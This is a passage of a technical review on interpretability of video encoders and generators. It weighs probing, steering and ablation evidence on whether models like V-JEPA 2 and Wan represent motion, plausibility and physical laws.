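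When Alam added the vector to VideoMAE's activations at layer 0, the resulting change at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the original vector. Adding it at layer 4 gave a similarity of 0.72. The layers in between therefore preserve part of the added vector and introduce other changes. VideoMAE's developers trained it with a decoder that produces pixels, so a researcher could decode the steered activations into video and look for an effect on the output, which Alam names as a natural next step.

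### Removing a motion subspace from V-JEPA 2

The workshop study *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* compares its interventions with four matched controls. It finds a subspace for motion direction at layer 7 of V-JEPA 2 Large and reports that removing it had 43 times the effect of removing random axes. The ratio was 54 in the Huge version and 5.3 on real videos from the Kinetics dataset. A large random disturbance can't easily explain such ratios, so the study is better evidence for a privileged set of axes than Alam's experiment or the steering in V-JEPA 2.

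A ratio doesn't give the size of the effect, though. A 43-point drop in score, compared with a 1-point drop for the control, gives the same ratio as a 0.43-point drop compared with a 0.01-point drop. The subspace also takes up 57% of the latent dimensions, or about 580 of 1,024, and probably contains information about position, speed and appearance as well as direction. The effect of removing it is therefore less specific to direction than the effect of Kim and colleagues' eight axes is to speed.

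The study also measured how well the subspace carries over between settings. The alignment score was only 0.35, but the subspace retained 99% of its causal effect. The study concludes that the causal structure is more stable than its geometry. This would be expected if only a few of the many axes mattered, because two large subspaces could share those few and differ in most of the others, and removing either one would have about the same effect.

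### Steering the motion in generated video

With generators, researchers can see the result of an intervention in the video itself. Kneifl and colleagues tried to make a ball roll right in videos where it would otherwise roll left. They fitted a probe for left against right on all of a layer's tokens at once, which gives a separate vector $d_i$ for each token $i$. During generation they turned each token's activations part of the way towards its vector. For vectors of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$ to each other, the new activations are

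$$\tilde h_i = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\, h_i + \frac{\sin(\alpha\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\, d_i .$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 0.275 in Wan 2.1 and 0.25 in the other two models. If $h_i$ and $d_i$ are perpendicular, a strength of 0.25 turns the activations by 22.5 degrees. Kneifl and colleagues applied the push at a single block and only in the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, from pure noise to about −20 dB. Other studies suggest that a generator determines an object's path during this phase.

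The test used 52 random seeds for which each model, without steering, produced a ball rolling left. The text prompt described a ball leaving the frame at the left or right edge. An automatic object detector tracked the ball in the steered video and classified its motion as left, right or unclear. For comparison, Kneifl and colleagues reversed the push, and in another set of runs they changed only the prompt, to describe the ball leaving at the right edge.

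| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the right, ball now rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt names the right edge, ball now rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Reversed push, ball now rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed push, ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a generator's output depends on activations from which a probe can read motion. The push worked better than the prompt in all three models. The difference is less certain in Wan, where a 15-point gap with 52 seeds could be due to chance. In the other two models, the prompt changed the direction in only one or two videos.

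The last row shows that the push also damaged videos. A ball that already rolls left should keep doing so after a reversed push, but in Open-Sora two thirds of the videos became unclear, which can mean that the ball moved vertically, extra objects appeared, or the picture broke down.

Damage of this kind makes the flip rates harder to interpret. The researchers selected seeds that happened to produce leftward motion, so a disturbance that only re-randomized the direction could send many balls to the right. It would do so for either sign of the push, but the reversed push never did, so the sign matters. A random push of the same strength would show how many of the flips come from disturbance alone.

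It is less clear what the push changes. Since the probe has separate weights for every place and time, it may rely only on where the ball is in each frame. For rightward motion, its weights might amount to "ball in the middle early, ball on the right later". Pushing the activations towards this pattern could add a path for the ball without changing any variable for velocity. Kneifl and colleagues describe most of the token vectors as close to zero and a few as large, because the ball covers few tokens. This would be consistent with an added path. One could test this by moving the ball's starting point and applying the same vectors. An added path would then be in the wrong place, whereas a code for velocity that is shared across the frame should still work.

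### Why speed and gravity could not be steered

Kneifl and colleagues could read speed and gravity well only from averaged activations, because they had too few videos to fit a probe with a separate vector for each token. An averaged probe supplies only one vector, and adding the same vector to every token didn't work even for steering the ball left or right. Small additions had no reliable effect on the ball, and larger ones ruined the video before the ball changed course.

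The size of the object explains much of this. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the $N$ tokens should each receive the same vector $d$ and the rest nothing. The squared lengths of the added vectors then sum to $fN\lVert d \rVert^2$. The average over all tokens is $fd$, and adding that to every token gives a sum of $f^2N\lVert d \rVert^2$, which is only $f$ times as large. Kneifl and colleagues estimate that averaging keeps about 3% of the signal. Raising the strength to compensate mainly pushes the background, which produces a smear or moves the whole picture.

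Pushing only the ball's tokens would avoid the problem, but the researcher would need to know where the ball will be before the video is generated. Kneifl and colleagues suggest tracking the object during generation. Until someone does this, the failure to steer speed and gravity reflects a limitation of the method and is hardly evidence that the generators don't use these quantities.

### Adding noise block by block

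Esmati and colleagues approached the question from the other side. Instead of pushing along a known axis, they disturbed whole blocks and looked for the ones that matter most for plausibility. While the model generated a video, they added random noise to the output of one block at every denoising step:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, \sigma(h) \odot \varepsilon ,$$

where $\sigma(h)$ is the spread of each token's activations and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Scaling the noise by $\sigma(h)$ keeps the disturbance comparable between blocks. They then ran the sampler backward from the finished video and applied their plausibility probes to the activations. A block's influence is the amount by which the probes rated the video less plausible than one generated from the same starting noise without interference.

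In the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, tested on 180 scenes, blocks 3 to 5 of 30 had the most influence, but plausibility was most readable at block 22. In CogVideoX, influence was even more concentrated in the first few blocks, but plausibility was most readable at block 21. In LTX, the early and late blocks had a large influence and the middle ones less, and plausibility was most readable at block 17. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the models establish physical structure early but make it most accessible to a linear probe only later.

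The blocks where these properties are easiest to read are clearly not the most influential ones, but the apparent influence of early blocks may have a simpler explanation. Noise added at block 3 passes through 26 more blocks, each of which can amplify the error, while noise added at block 22 passes through only seven. Early blocks might therefore seem influential for almost any property of the video, including sharpness and colour. LTX's late peak shows that this can't be the only factor.

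The measure of success also has a weakness. The noise disturbs everything a block represents, so the generated video may look worse, and a probe fitted on clean videos may then rate it as implausible even though its physics is intact. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probes' biases. Human ratings of plausibility and picture quality for the same videos would help to separate implausible physics from poor picture quality.

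Noise also can't show whether the plausibility signal at block 22 affects the output. Testing that would require removing only the plausibility axes at that block and comparing the resulting videos with those from an equally large random removal. If the videos broke physical rules no more often than the controls, generation would not need this signal, even though it is the most readable plausibility signal in the network.

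## What a successful or failed probe shows

Esmati and colleagues also use the plausibility probes that scored those noise experiments as their main evidence for a bolder claim, that video diffusion models "know more than they show". They ran each generator's sampler backward on films from IntPhys and InfLevel and fitted a linear probe at every block, on the average of all tokens. The probe had to classify each film separately, which is harder than picking the impossible film out of a pair.

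At the halfway noise level, accuracy was 81.27% for the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 Large, averaged over all blocks and all categories of the two benchmarks. Wan's best block reached 88.90%. Linear probes on the clean latents of the three generators were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. Video generators often produce videos that break basic physical rules.
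2. A linear probe on their activations can tell possible videos from impossible ones.
3. A linear probe on the clean latent cannot.
4. From 2 and 3: the transformer constructs the information about plausibility itself.
5. From 1 and 2: the model has physical knowledge that its videos don't show.

Other researchers' evaluations support the first premise well, but Esmati and colleagues did not check whether their own three generators break the same rules that the probes can detect. The step to 4 assumes that information is absent from the activations if a linear probe can't recover it. The step to 5 assumes that someone has examined the model's output as carefully as its activations were probed. Ghorbani disputed both assumptions in November 2026.

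### Information and usable information

At every denoising step, a diffusion model's output implies a guess at the finished sample, the clean-sample estimate. For a generator like Wan, with $v$ for the predicted direction towards the clean latent and $t$ for the weight of the noise, it is

$$\hat z_0 = z_t + t\, v(z_t, t).$$

The network computes $v$ from its activations, so the estimate depends only on those activations and the noisy input. Computation cannot create information about something outside it, a result known as the data-processing inequality. For any property $y$ of the video, and with $a_\ell$ for all the activations at layer $\ell$,

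$$I(y; \hat z_0) \le I(y; a_\ell, z_t).$$

In models that feed the text prompt into every layer, the prompt belongs on the right-hand side as well.

The estimate therefore can't contain anything about $y$ that the activations and the noisy input lack. If a probe scores higher on the activations than on the estimate, this shows hidden knowledge only if the activations hold information about $y$ that the estimate has dropped. The other possible reason is that both hold the information, but the probe can read it more easily from the activations.

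The first reason does not apply when the comparison is with the input, because the model computes its activations from the input. In a backward run, therefore, no layer of Wan can contain more information about plausibility than the clean latent and the prompt together, whatever score a linear probe gets on the latent.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. It contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Anyone else learns nothing from it. They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readouts:

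$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest expected loss that any readout in the set can achieve, without $X$ in the first term and with $X$ in the second. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow through computation. Decrypting the message increases it, and so can a layer of a transformer. For linear readouts and squared error, usable information equals R² times the variance of $y$, so a linear probe's score measures usable information and leaves the total unknown.

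In a made-up example, a video has two frames, and one number per frame records whether an object is present. The video is impossible if the object appears from nowhere or vanishes.

| Video | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Possible? | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |

The two frame numbers fully determine the answer, but a linear probe can't read it from them because A and B add up to the same numbers as C and D. For the same reason, it couldn't read speed from the ball's positions. If a layer computes the absolute change, a linear probe on that layer is right every time, even though the layer has added no information about plausibility. The layer has even lost some information about the scene, because the absolute change is 1 whether the object appeared or vanished.

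### What a layer adds to the model's own estimate

To test whether a generator's layers contain information that its output doesn't show, a study has to probe the model's estimate as thoroughly as its layers. Ghorbani did this with three generators of human movement, MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, aiming to show that they too contain such information. The recordings cover all eight layers at six points along each model's own sampling path, for 9,000 movements from 250 prompts and almost 9,000 more from prompts about jumping.

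One target was dynamic balance, which is how far a point calculated from the position and velocity of the body's centre of mass lies inside or outside the area under the feet. The scores below are for predictions of the finished movement made after 10 denoising steps in the 50-step version of MDM.

| What the readout receives | Type of readout | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-sample estimate | linear | 0.77 |
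| Clean-sample estimate | balance calculated from its joints | 0.78 |
| Last layer | linear | 0.85 |
| Last layer | tuned | 0.86 |
| Clean-sample estimate | tuned | 0.89 |
| Estimate and last layer | tuned | 0.89 |

The first three rows look like evidence of hidden knowledge, and a study with only those rows would probably have reported it. The tuned readouts are either linear or small neural networks, whichever did better on prompts set aside for the choice. With these readouts, the estimate performs better. Part of its lead comes from physical quantities, such as balance and foot contact, that Ghorbani calculated from the estimate and gave to the readout. Without them, the two perform about equally well.

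Even a tie would leave a question open, because the layer and the estimate might hold different parts of the answer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by fitting one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation. Here the baseline is the estimate:

$$\text{gain} = R^2(\text{estimate and layer}) - R^2(\text{estimate}).$$

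The method can change conclusions about which layers hold information. In the language model RoBERTa, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information available from the word itself fades, while the information that depends on context lasts into deeper layers.

In Ghorbani's experiment, adding a layer gained at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the body is in flight, in all three models. A null result like this is informative only if the procedure can detect a small gain, so Ghorbani added an artificial signal worth 0.005 in R² to the activations. The procedure detected the signal for balance. For flight, the main score did not detect it, but a score that compared movements from the same prompt at the same frame did.

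For the fall rate of jumps, however, adding a layer's activations to the estimate raised the readout's R² from 0.35 to 0.43 in the 50-step MDM, a gain of 0.077 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The gain in the 1,000-step version was 0.076. The layers therefore contained usable information about how fast a body would fall that no readout could get from the estimate. In both versions the gain had fallen to 0.043 after two fifths of the denoising steps, and in the 50-step version it was below 0.02 after three fifths. It has to disappear by the end because the estimate is then the finished movement. In MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it vanished in one of two repeat fits.

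These results make step 5 doubtful as a general rule, but they don't refute it for video. Under the data-processing inequality, the activations can contain more information than the estimate, so a stronger readout might find information in the layers that Ghorbani's readouts missed. The movement generators are also much smaller than Wan, and their output is already in physical coordinates. A video generator's estimate is a compressed video, which may be much harder to read.

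### Plausibility in the clean latent

Ghorbani also re-examined premise 3, using the autoencoder of Wan 2.1 and 360 IntPhys videos. The table gives the accuracy of several linear readouts of the clean latent. Chance accuracy is 50% in both columns.

| What the linear readout receives | Pairs | Single films |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time and space | 52% | 50% |
| Average over space, each time step separate | 50% | 52% |
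| Each time step on a 4-by-4 grid | 54% | 51% |
| The same, plus changes between time steps | 52% | 53% |
| Absolute changes between time steps, on the grid | 78% | 62% |

The first row confirms the result of Esmati and colleagues. In the last row, a fixed step replaces the changes with their absolute values before the linear readout. This is enough to make plausibility readable, so the latent already contained the information.

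Averaging over time discards the order of events, which explains the failure in the first row. It doesn't explain the failures in the next three rows, which probably result from the way IntPhys combines two beginnings with two endings. If every part of the latent depended only on its own few frames, a linear readout would give each film a score of $b + e$, where $b$ depends on the beginning and $e$ on the ending. The possible films would score $b_1 + e_1$ and $b_2 + e_2$, and the impossible ones $b_1 + e_2$ and $b_2 + e_1$.

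If $e_1$ is larger than $e_2$, the first possible film scores higher than the impossible film with the same beginning, and the second possible film scores lower than the impossible film that shares its beginning. The same happens with pairs that share an ending, so the readout ranks exactly half the pairs correctly whatever its weights. A real autoencoder mixes neighbouring frames somewhat, so the 50% figure is approximate, and the observed 50–54% is close to it. A linear readout of the latent was almost certain to fail on these films, so its failure is very weak support for step 4.

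More flexible probes can fail too. Ghorbani trained a small neural network on the same grid and its changes over time, but the network got only 54% of pairs right. It could in principle have learned to take absolute values, but about 290 training films were evidently too few.

Absolute change was one of ten readouts that Ghorbani tried, so its good result could have been luck. But readouts that used it on the grid did best in each of the three parts of IntPhys, with 78–82% of pairs correct. The average change between time steps is at most 3% larger in the impossible films, so absolute change is not just a crude sign of editing. The readout seems to pick up local events such as an object vanishing. Detecting such events requires rather little knowledge of physics, and the probes on Wan's transformer may rely partly on the same cue.

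The transformer still seems to make plausibility considerably easier to read. On single films, the readout of the latent was right 62% of the time, while Esmati and colleagues' probes on Wan averaged 81%. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because their figure covers InfLevel as well as IntPhys.

### Does the objection extend to speed and gravity?

Kneifl and colleagues compare probes on a generator's activations with a linear probe on its input. This comparison measures how much easier the transformer makes a quantity to read. Generators cannot literally "add information their input does not carry", as the paper concludes, because the activations are a function of the noised latent, the first frame and an empty prompt.

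Ghorbani did not retest the velocity and gravity results. One open question is whether a better readout could recover gravity from the clean latent. It may well, because gravity is a constant second difference of heights. Unlike the averaged linear baseline, a readout that located the ball at each time step and kept the steps in order could calculate it.

It is also unclear whether the activations contain anything about gravity or speed that the clean-sample estimate lacks at the same noise level, because Kneifl and colleagues did not read either quantity from the estimate. At −40 dB, speed can already be read from Wan's activations, but the estimate may also show a blurred ball rolling at roughly the right speed.

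The results for human movement don't clearly predict what would happen with gravity. The balance and flight results suggest that a good readout of the estimate would match the activations. But fall rate is the most similar to gravity of Ghorbani's targets, and for fall rate the layers did add information early on. The similarity is limited because fall rate varies across MDM's jumps through the model's own errors, while gravity varies across the Genesis clips by design. Ghorbani proposes measuring the fall rate of a tracked object in generated video, with the decoded estimate as the baseline.

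Subtracting the input's score from the activations' score can also hide a contribution from the model. Probes for motion direction score about the same on Open-Sora's activations as on its input, but they might be reading different parts of the answer. If so, a probe given both would score higher than a probe given either one, which conditional probing can test.

The objection does not affect the descriptive finding that a linear probe predicts gravity far better from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX than from their input.

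### Probe strength and the ranking of encoders and generators

How much usable information a network contains depends on which readouts are permitted, so changing the probe can change how networks rank. Esmati and colleagues ranked generators first, while *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) ranked the V-JEPA encoders first and the generator LTX-Video last. The table gives the share of Minimal Video Pairs in which a probe at each network's best layer classified both videos correctly. Independent coin flips would give 25%.

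| Network | Linear | Small neural network | Temporal attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.7% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.3% | 86.8% | 93.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.9% | 70.8% | 93.7% |
| VideoMAE | 37.5% | 64.4% | 92.0% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 38.6% | 66.1% | 91.1% |
| LTX-Video | 50.0% | 69.2% | 84.3% |

The generator ranks first with linear probes and last with temporal attentive probes. Punzo and colleagues base their ranking mainly on the attentive probes, which receive every token instead of an average. One attention layer lets the tokens exchange information, and a second combines them into a single vector for classification. Such a probe can compare time steps itself, which a linear probe on an average can't do.

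The two columns therefore measure different things. A high linear score means that the network already encodes plausibility in a form that a weighted sum can read after averaging. A high attentive score means that the tokens retain enough detail for a small transformer to compute plausibility from them. Raw pixels retain all the detail too, so the attentive scores need a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

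Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probes with shuffled labels, and the pair scores fell to between 9% and 17%. This makes a leak between training and test videos unlikely. It can't show how much the original scores depended on the probe's own computation rather than the model's activations, because even a powerful probe can't predict random labels on new videos better than chance.

Esmati and colleagues used linear probes on token averages, and LTX-Video also does best on Minimal Video Pairs with such probes. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from the choice of probe. Punzo and colleagues also took LTX-Video's best score from 40 combinations of depth and noise level, but each encoder's best score from only four depths, which slightly favours LTX-Video.

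Averaging over blocks may also explain part of the disagreement. The early layers of V-JEPA 2 are at chance on plausibility, which lowers its average. An encoder with a third of its layers at 50% and the rest at 82% would average 71.3%, almost exactly the figure for V-JEPA 2 Large. If plausibility became readable earlier in Wan than in V-JEPA 2, Wan's average would be higher even if its best blocks were no better. Choosing each network's best block on one set of videos and comparing those blocks on another would avoid this problem.

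The generators' lead also depends on the benchmark. On IntPhys 2, which is harder and has more realistic scenes and moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues found that every network scored between roughly 55% and 68% on single films. Generators and encoders were about level, though encoders were better at detecting changes in an object's properties, and LTX replaced Wan as the best generator. Punzo and colleagues got similar results with linear probes, 57–62% on single films. Neither study found a clear advantage for either family with linear probes.

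With attentive probes, the encoders do score higher on IntPhys 2, but their order is unstable. The test set has only 51 scenes. In one run, V-JEPA 2 ranked all four films correctly in 78.4% of scenes and VideoMAE in 76.5%, a difference of one scene.

In one version of the study, an attentive probe on VideoMAE-v2 scored 15.7% on this test, slightly below chance, and Punzo and colleagues suspected that the probe's training had been unstable. In another version, the same kind of probe on the same encoder scored 62.8%. Even without the second result, the low score could not have meant that the information was missing, because a linear probe on VideoMAE-v2 had reached 47.1%.

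## What readable variables say about the physics a model has learned

Joseph and colleagues also used their probes to take a side in a debate about how people reason about physics. One view, which they trace to Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), is that the mind works like a video game's physics engine. It keeps a compact description of the scene, such as each object's position and velocity, and runs it forward in time. The other view is that people rely on rules and shortcuts suited to the task. Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue (2017), whom Joseph and colleagues place on this side, wrote about everyday reasoning with containers. Someone who drops a marble into a box and closes the lid can tell that the marble will go wherever the box goes without knowing where in the box it is, whereas a simulation would need a starting position.

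In practice, a physics engine reuses one velocity variable for every question about a ball, such as where it will be in a second or whether a film of it is physically possible, whereas a collection of shortcuts could answer each question from different cues.

### Five predictions of the physics-engine view

Joseph and colleagues derived five predictions from the first view and report that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 contradict all of them. They conclude that the encoders favour the shortcut account. The experiments test the predictions unevenly:

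| Prediction | Finding | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| The network computes acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as speed | Poorly: the accelerating balls all start from rest, so distance travelled gives away their acceleration |
| It stores motion as $(v_x, v_y)$ | Speed is readable early, direction only later | Fairly well, but an engine could use either form |
| The same motion variables serve several tasks | Axes for direction and plausibility overlap no more than random ones | Poorly: a simulator could show the same pattern |
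| Each variable takes up few dimensions | Dozens of probes in a row can read direction | Poorly: a simple code can also yield many probes |
| Each object has its own store | Many patches carry the ball's direction | Hardly at all: each clip has only one ball |

The second prediction has the strongest data. V-JEPA 2 Large's direction score of 0.97 is too high for a layer that holds only $v_x$ and $v_y$, so the encoder must hold direction in a form that doesn't depend on speed. The velocity components become readable at about the same depth, but this adds little evidence, because the sine and cosine of the direction alone would predict velocity with an R² of 0.80. A physics engine could also store speed and heading instead of two velocity components without losing information, so the result concerns the choice of coordinates and isn't evidence against an engine.

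The fourth prediction has a similar problem even if one accepts the dimension counts, because a distributed code doesn't show that the computation is a shortcut. A computer's physics engine stores a ball's speed as 64 bits spread over 64 memory cells. It is still a physics engine because it updates those bits by the same rule every time and uses the same stored value for every purpose.

Tests that remove or change a cue give better evidence for shortcuts. In the falling-sphere experiment by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform. A physics engine that represented the platform would have treated the two cases differently. The experiment tested the encoder and predictor together, on only one kind of event.

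### The best reply for the physics engine

Generators offer some support for the physics-engine view, because their readouts look much more like variables that belong to objects. In Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX, Kneifl and colleagues read speed and gravity best at the ball itself, and their probes trained on two balls also worked on five. A model that stored these variables separately for each object would produce this pattern.

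There is also evidence that a generator uses such a variable. For *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) rendered falling, rolling and colliding objects in realistic rooms and probed the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. They averaged the tokens on each object at each time step and fitted linear probes at every block and at five noise levels. From the first block on, the probes could read an object's position and whether it was touching something. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights also scored above chance, as expected from the token grid, but less well.

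They then removed the position axes from the activations, and Wan's error at its own denoising task grew far more than when they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, or other axes that accounted for as much of the variance. This test measures the model's output, whereas the steering experiments on V-JEPA 2 measured the reading of a second probe. However, removing the position axes also deletes the average activation along them, and the equal-variance control matches only the variance around the average. If that average is large, deleting it could increase the error for reasons unrelated to the object's position.

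The same experiments give the defender less support on velocity, which Jain and Wu could read only weakly, along with rotation. An engine can't compute the next frame from an object's position without its velocity. Speed scores in Wan 2.1 were nearly perfect, but the task was quite different. A rolling ball in the Genesis clips keeps one speed, so a probe can average over all the time steps. Jain and Wu tried to read what a physics engine needs, the velocity of each object at each step, including objects that tumble, collide and come to rest. They also filmed every scene from a different angle and used a smaller model.

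Joseph and colleagues themselves provide another point in the defender's favour. They mention Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of fluids and other continuous media, in which changing activations along a few axes produced recognisable physical effects. They take this to mean that whether a network forms compact variables depends on what it learns from. But Walrus receives physical quantities as input, whereas a video model has to infer them from pixels, and an effect in a fluid is different from the state of an object. Walrus therefore shows that compact control is possible in a transformer trained on physics, but provides little evidence about what V-JEPA 2 contains.

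### States and laws

A probe for speed tests whether the activations represent a state: this ball moves at this speed. A law says how states change. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, write the distinction down for video. If $z_t$ holds the physical variables at frame $t$, $\delta$ is the time between frames and $R$ turns variables into a picture $I_t$, then

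$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \delta F(z_t), \qquad I_t = R(z_t).$$

The state is $z_t$ and the law is $F$. For a ball at height $y$ with upward velocity $v$, the state is $(y, v)$ and the law is $F(y, v) = (v, -g)$. Height changes at the rate $v$, and velocity changes at the constant rate $-g$, whatever the ball's height, speed or colour.

The probes in the two main studies read states or constants. The strength of gravity is a borderline case because it is a parameter of the law, but reading it accurately does not test $F$. The network may have estimated how sharply one ball's path curves without being able to apply the same acceleration to another ball.

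To test whether a model has learned the law, the input must not already contain the answer, which means either hiding the later frames or changing the state partway through. The ball in a real clip obeys gravity, so any accurate readout of its velocity will fall by $g\delta$ at each time step, whether or not the model has learned the law.

Suppose a researcher raises the encoded horizontal velocity of a ball in free flight by 12 centimetres per second and lets the model compute the rest of its prediction. After 12 frames at 24 frames per second, the ball should be 6 centimetres further along than it would have been without the change, its horizontal velocity should still be 12 centimetres per second higher, and its fall should be the same. The test would measure how closely the model's predictions match these numbers, and whether they still match for combinations of speed, size and colour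 that the model has never encountered.

Such a test suits a model that predicts later frames from earlier ones. A diffusion transformer works on all the frames together, so it has no step in which one state produces the next. A law could still be present as a constraint on all the frames jointly. One could test for this by fixing the motion in the first half of the clip and checking whether the second half adjusts.

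Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, studied small models that receive the positions and velocities of objects instead of video. The models observe eight frames and predict the next eight. Removing the activations associated with contact made predictions worse around collisions, the clearest effect in the study. Removing those associated with hidden objects also made predictions worse while an object was out of sight, but the effect was not clearly different from that of the control removals. The experiment shows that a readable pattern can matter for prediction during the events it relates to, but it doesn't measure whether the prediction changes by the amount that a physical law requires.

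### Outside the training range

Extrapolation tests whether a model has learned a physical law without examining its activations, because a law holds at speeds missing from the training data and a memorised pattern may not. Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers from scratch on simple two-dimensional animations of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways. The models received three frames, enough to determine the velocity, and generated the rest. The researchers then tracked the balls in the generated frames and compared the balls' velocities with the simulator's.

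For balls moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new clips within the training range. This is almost perfect, since tracking the balls in the true videos already gives an error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. In a smaller model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

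The mistakes suggest that the models copy the nearest training example. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction after the opening frames. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues found that colour had the most influence on which examples the models copied, followed by size, velocity and shape.

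Results were better for new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, and ten of these were kept for testing. As the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%.

These models are much smaller than Wan 2.1 and were trained only on toy animations, so the figures don't transfer to current generators. The experiment also leaves open where the error arises, because Kang and colleagues regarded the inside of the network as inaccessible and judged only its predictions. If a probe could correctly read a very fast ball's speed from the model's activations on the three given frames, the model would represent the ball's state correctly but would not have learned the law of motion. If the probe instead read the top speed of the training range,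 the error would already be present in the model's representation of the state. The two failures look the same in the output, but the probe would distinguish them.

### Why readable motion can still come out wrong

Large generators also get motion wrong, and benchmarks now measure the error. Physics-IQ compares generated continuations with repeated recordings of real experiments. Tang and colleagues ran the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B on 42 of the 66 Physics-IQ scenarios, and it scored 0.242. *RigidBench* uses a simulator instead, so the true path of every object is known. Eight models, among them Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, received the first frame and a short description such as "an apple is dropping".

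No model did best on all ten of Jain and Wu's measures. Across the eight models, those whose videos looked more like the reference tended to make larger errors in the objects' three-dimensional paths, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation depends heavily on two versions of Seedance, which had the lowest visual similarity and the smallest errors, and it falls to about 0.5 without them.

All eight models had their largest path errors in free fall, which involves a single object. Jain and Wu attribute this to the length of the motion, since an early error carries over into every later frame. But an object dropped from 50 to 70 centimetres lands within about nine of the clip's 49 frames. The errors are also surprisingly large, averaging four to six times the distance the object should have moved, whereas an object that hung in the air would have an error of about that distance. Some objects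 may have strayed far, but the measure also relies on depth estimated from the generated video, and errors in that estimate could account for much of the total. Comparing the two-dimensional paths in the picture for each task would show whether free fall is really the hardest.

A model can have readable motion variables and still produce such videos. Part of the explanation lies in what researchers probe. Kneifl and colleagues read speed from noised versions of correct videos, so the input already contained the right motion. During generation, the model has to determine the motion itself. A ball in the resulting video may slow down for no reason, and a probe may still read its speed accurately at every moment, even though the motion is wrong.

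Generators seem better at recognising real motion than at producing it. *Proprio* (2026) found that a generator's denoising error was lower for the real video than for the generator's physically implausible version in 82.2% of pairs. Real and generated videos also differ in texture, sharpness and other ways, so physics may not explain all of the gap.

#### Attention that fixes the path too early

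*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, by Yueyan Li and colleagues, offers a more specific explanation. The study follows the smallest Wan 2.1 model as it generates a basketball that falls and bounces. At first, the attention from the video to the word "basketball" shows several candidate places for the ball in each frame. By about step 5 of 50, each frame has only one.

Only a few attention heads drive this process. In two groups of heads, attention traces the ball's path equally clearly. Switching off one group made the path collapse, but switching off the other left it essentially unchanged. The second group is like a variable that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

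The failures arise when the frames settle in the wrong order. Rotary position encoding weakens attention between distant places, so a candidate position for the ball gets most of its support from the same spot in other frames. In one failed video, the model had two candidate positions in latent frame 14. The lower, physically reasonable one was stronger at step 2. By step 3, the ball had almost settled at a higher position in frame 10, and the candidate near that height in frame 14 overtook the lower one. In the finished video, the ball bounced in mid-air and stopped.

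Li and colleagues tested this account by making attention weaken more slowly with distance during the first five steps. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 prompts, the share of videos that passed for physical common sense rose from 29.5% to 39.9%, and in a fine-tuned version of the model it rose from 35.6% to 42.0%. This is good evidence that early attention contributes to the failures, but three fifths of the videos still failed, so it can't be the whole cause. Rewriting the prompts helped more, raising the original score to 44.3%, mainly because the model then followed its instructions better. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the corresponding doubt about successes, since an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt mentions the fall.

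In this account, the model sets the ball's position in every frame and then makes the positions consistent with each other, rather than carrying a velocity forward. That would fit the finding that Wan 2.2 relies on position and has a weak velocity signal. It would also fit the possibility that Kneifl and colleagues reversed a ball's direction by adding a path for it. None of these experiments was designed to distinguish between the two ways of planning motion, and they used three different versions of Wan. But if generators plan paths rather than apply forces, a path could be smooth and readable but physically impossible.

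#### Speed in driving models

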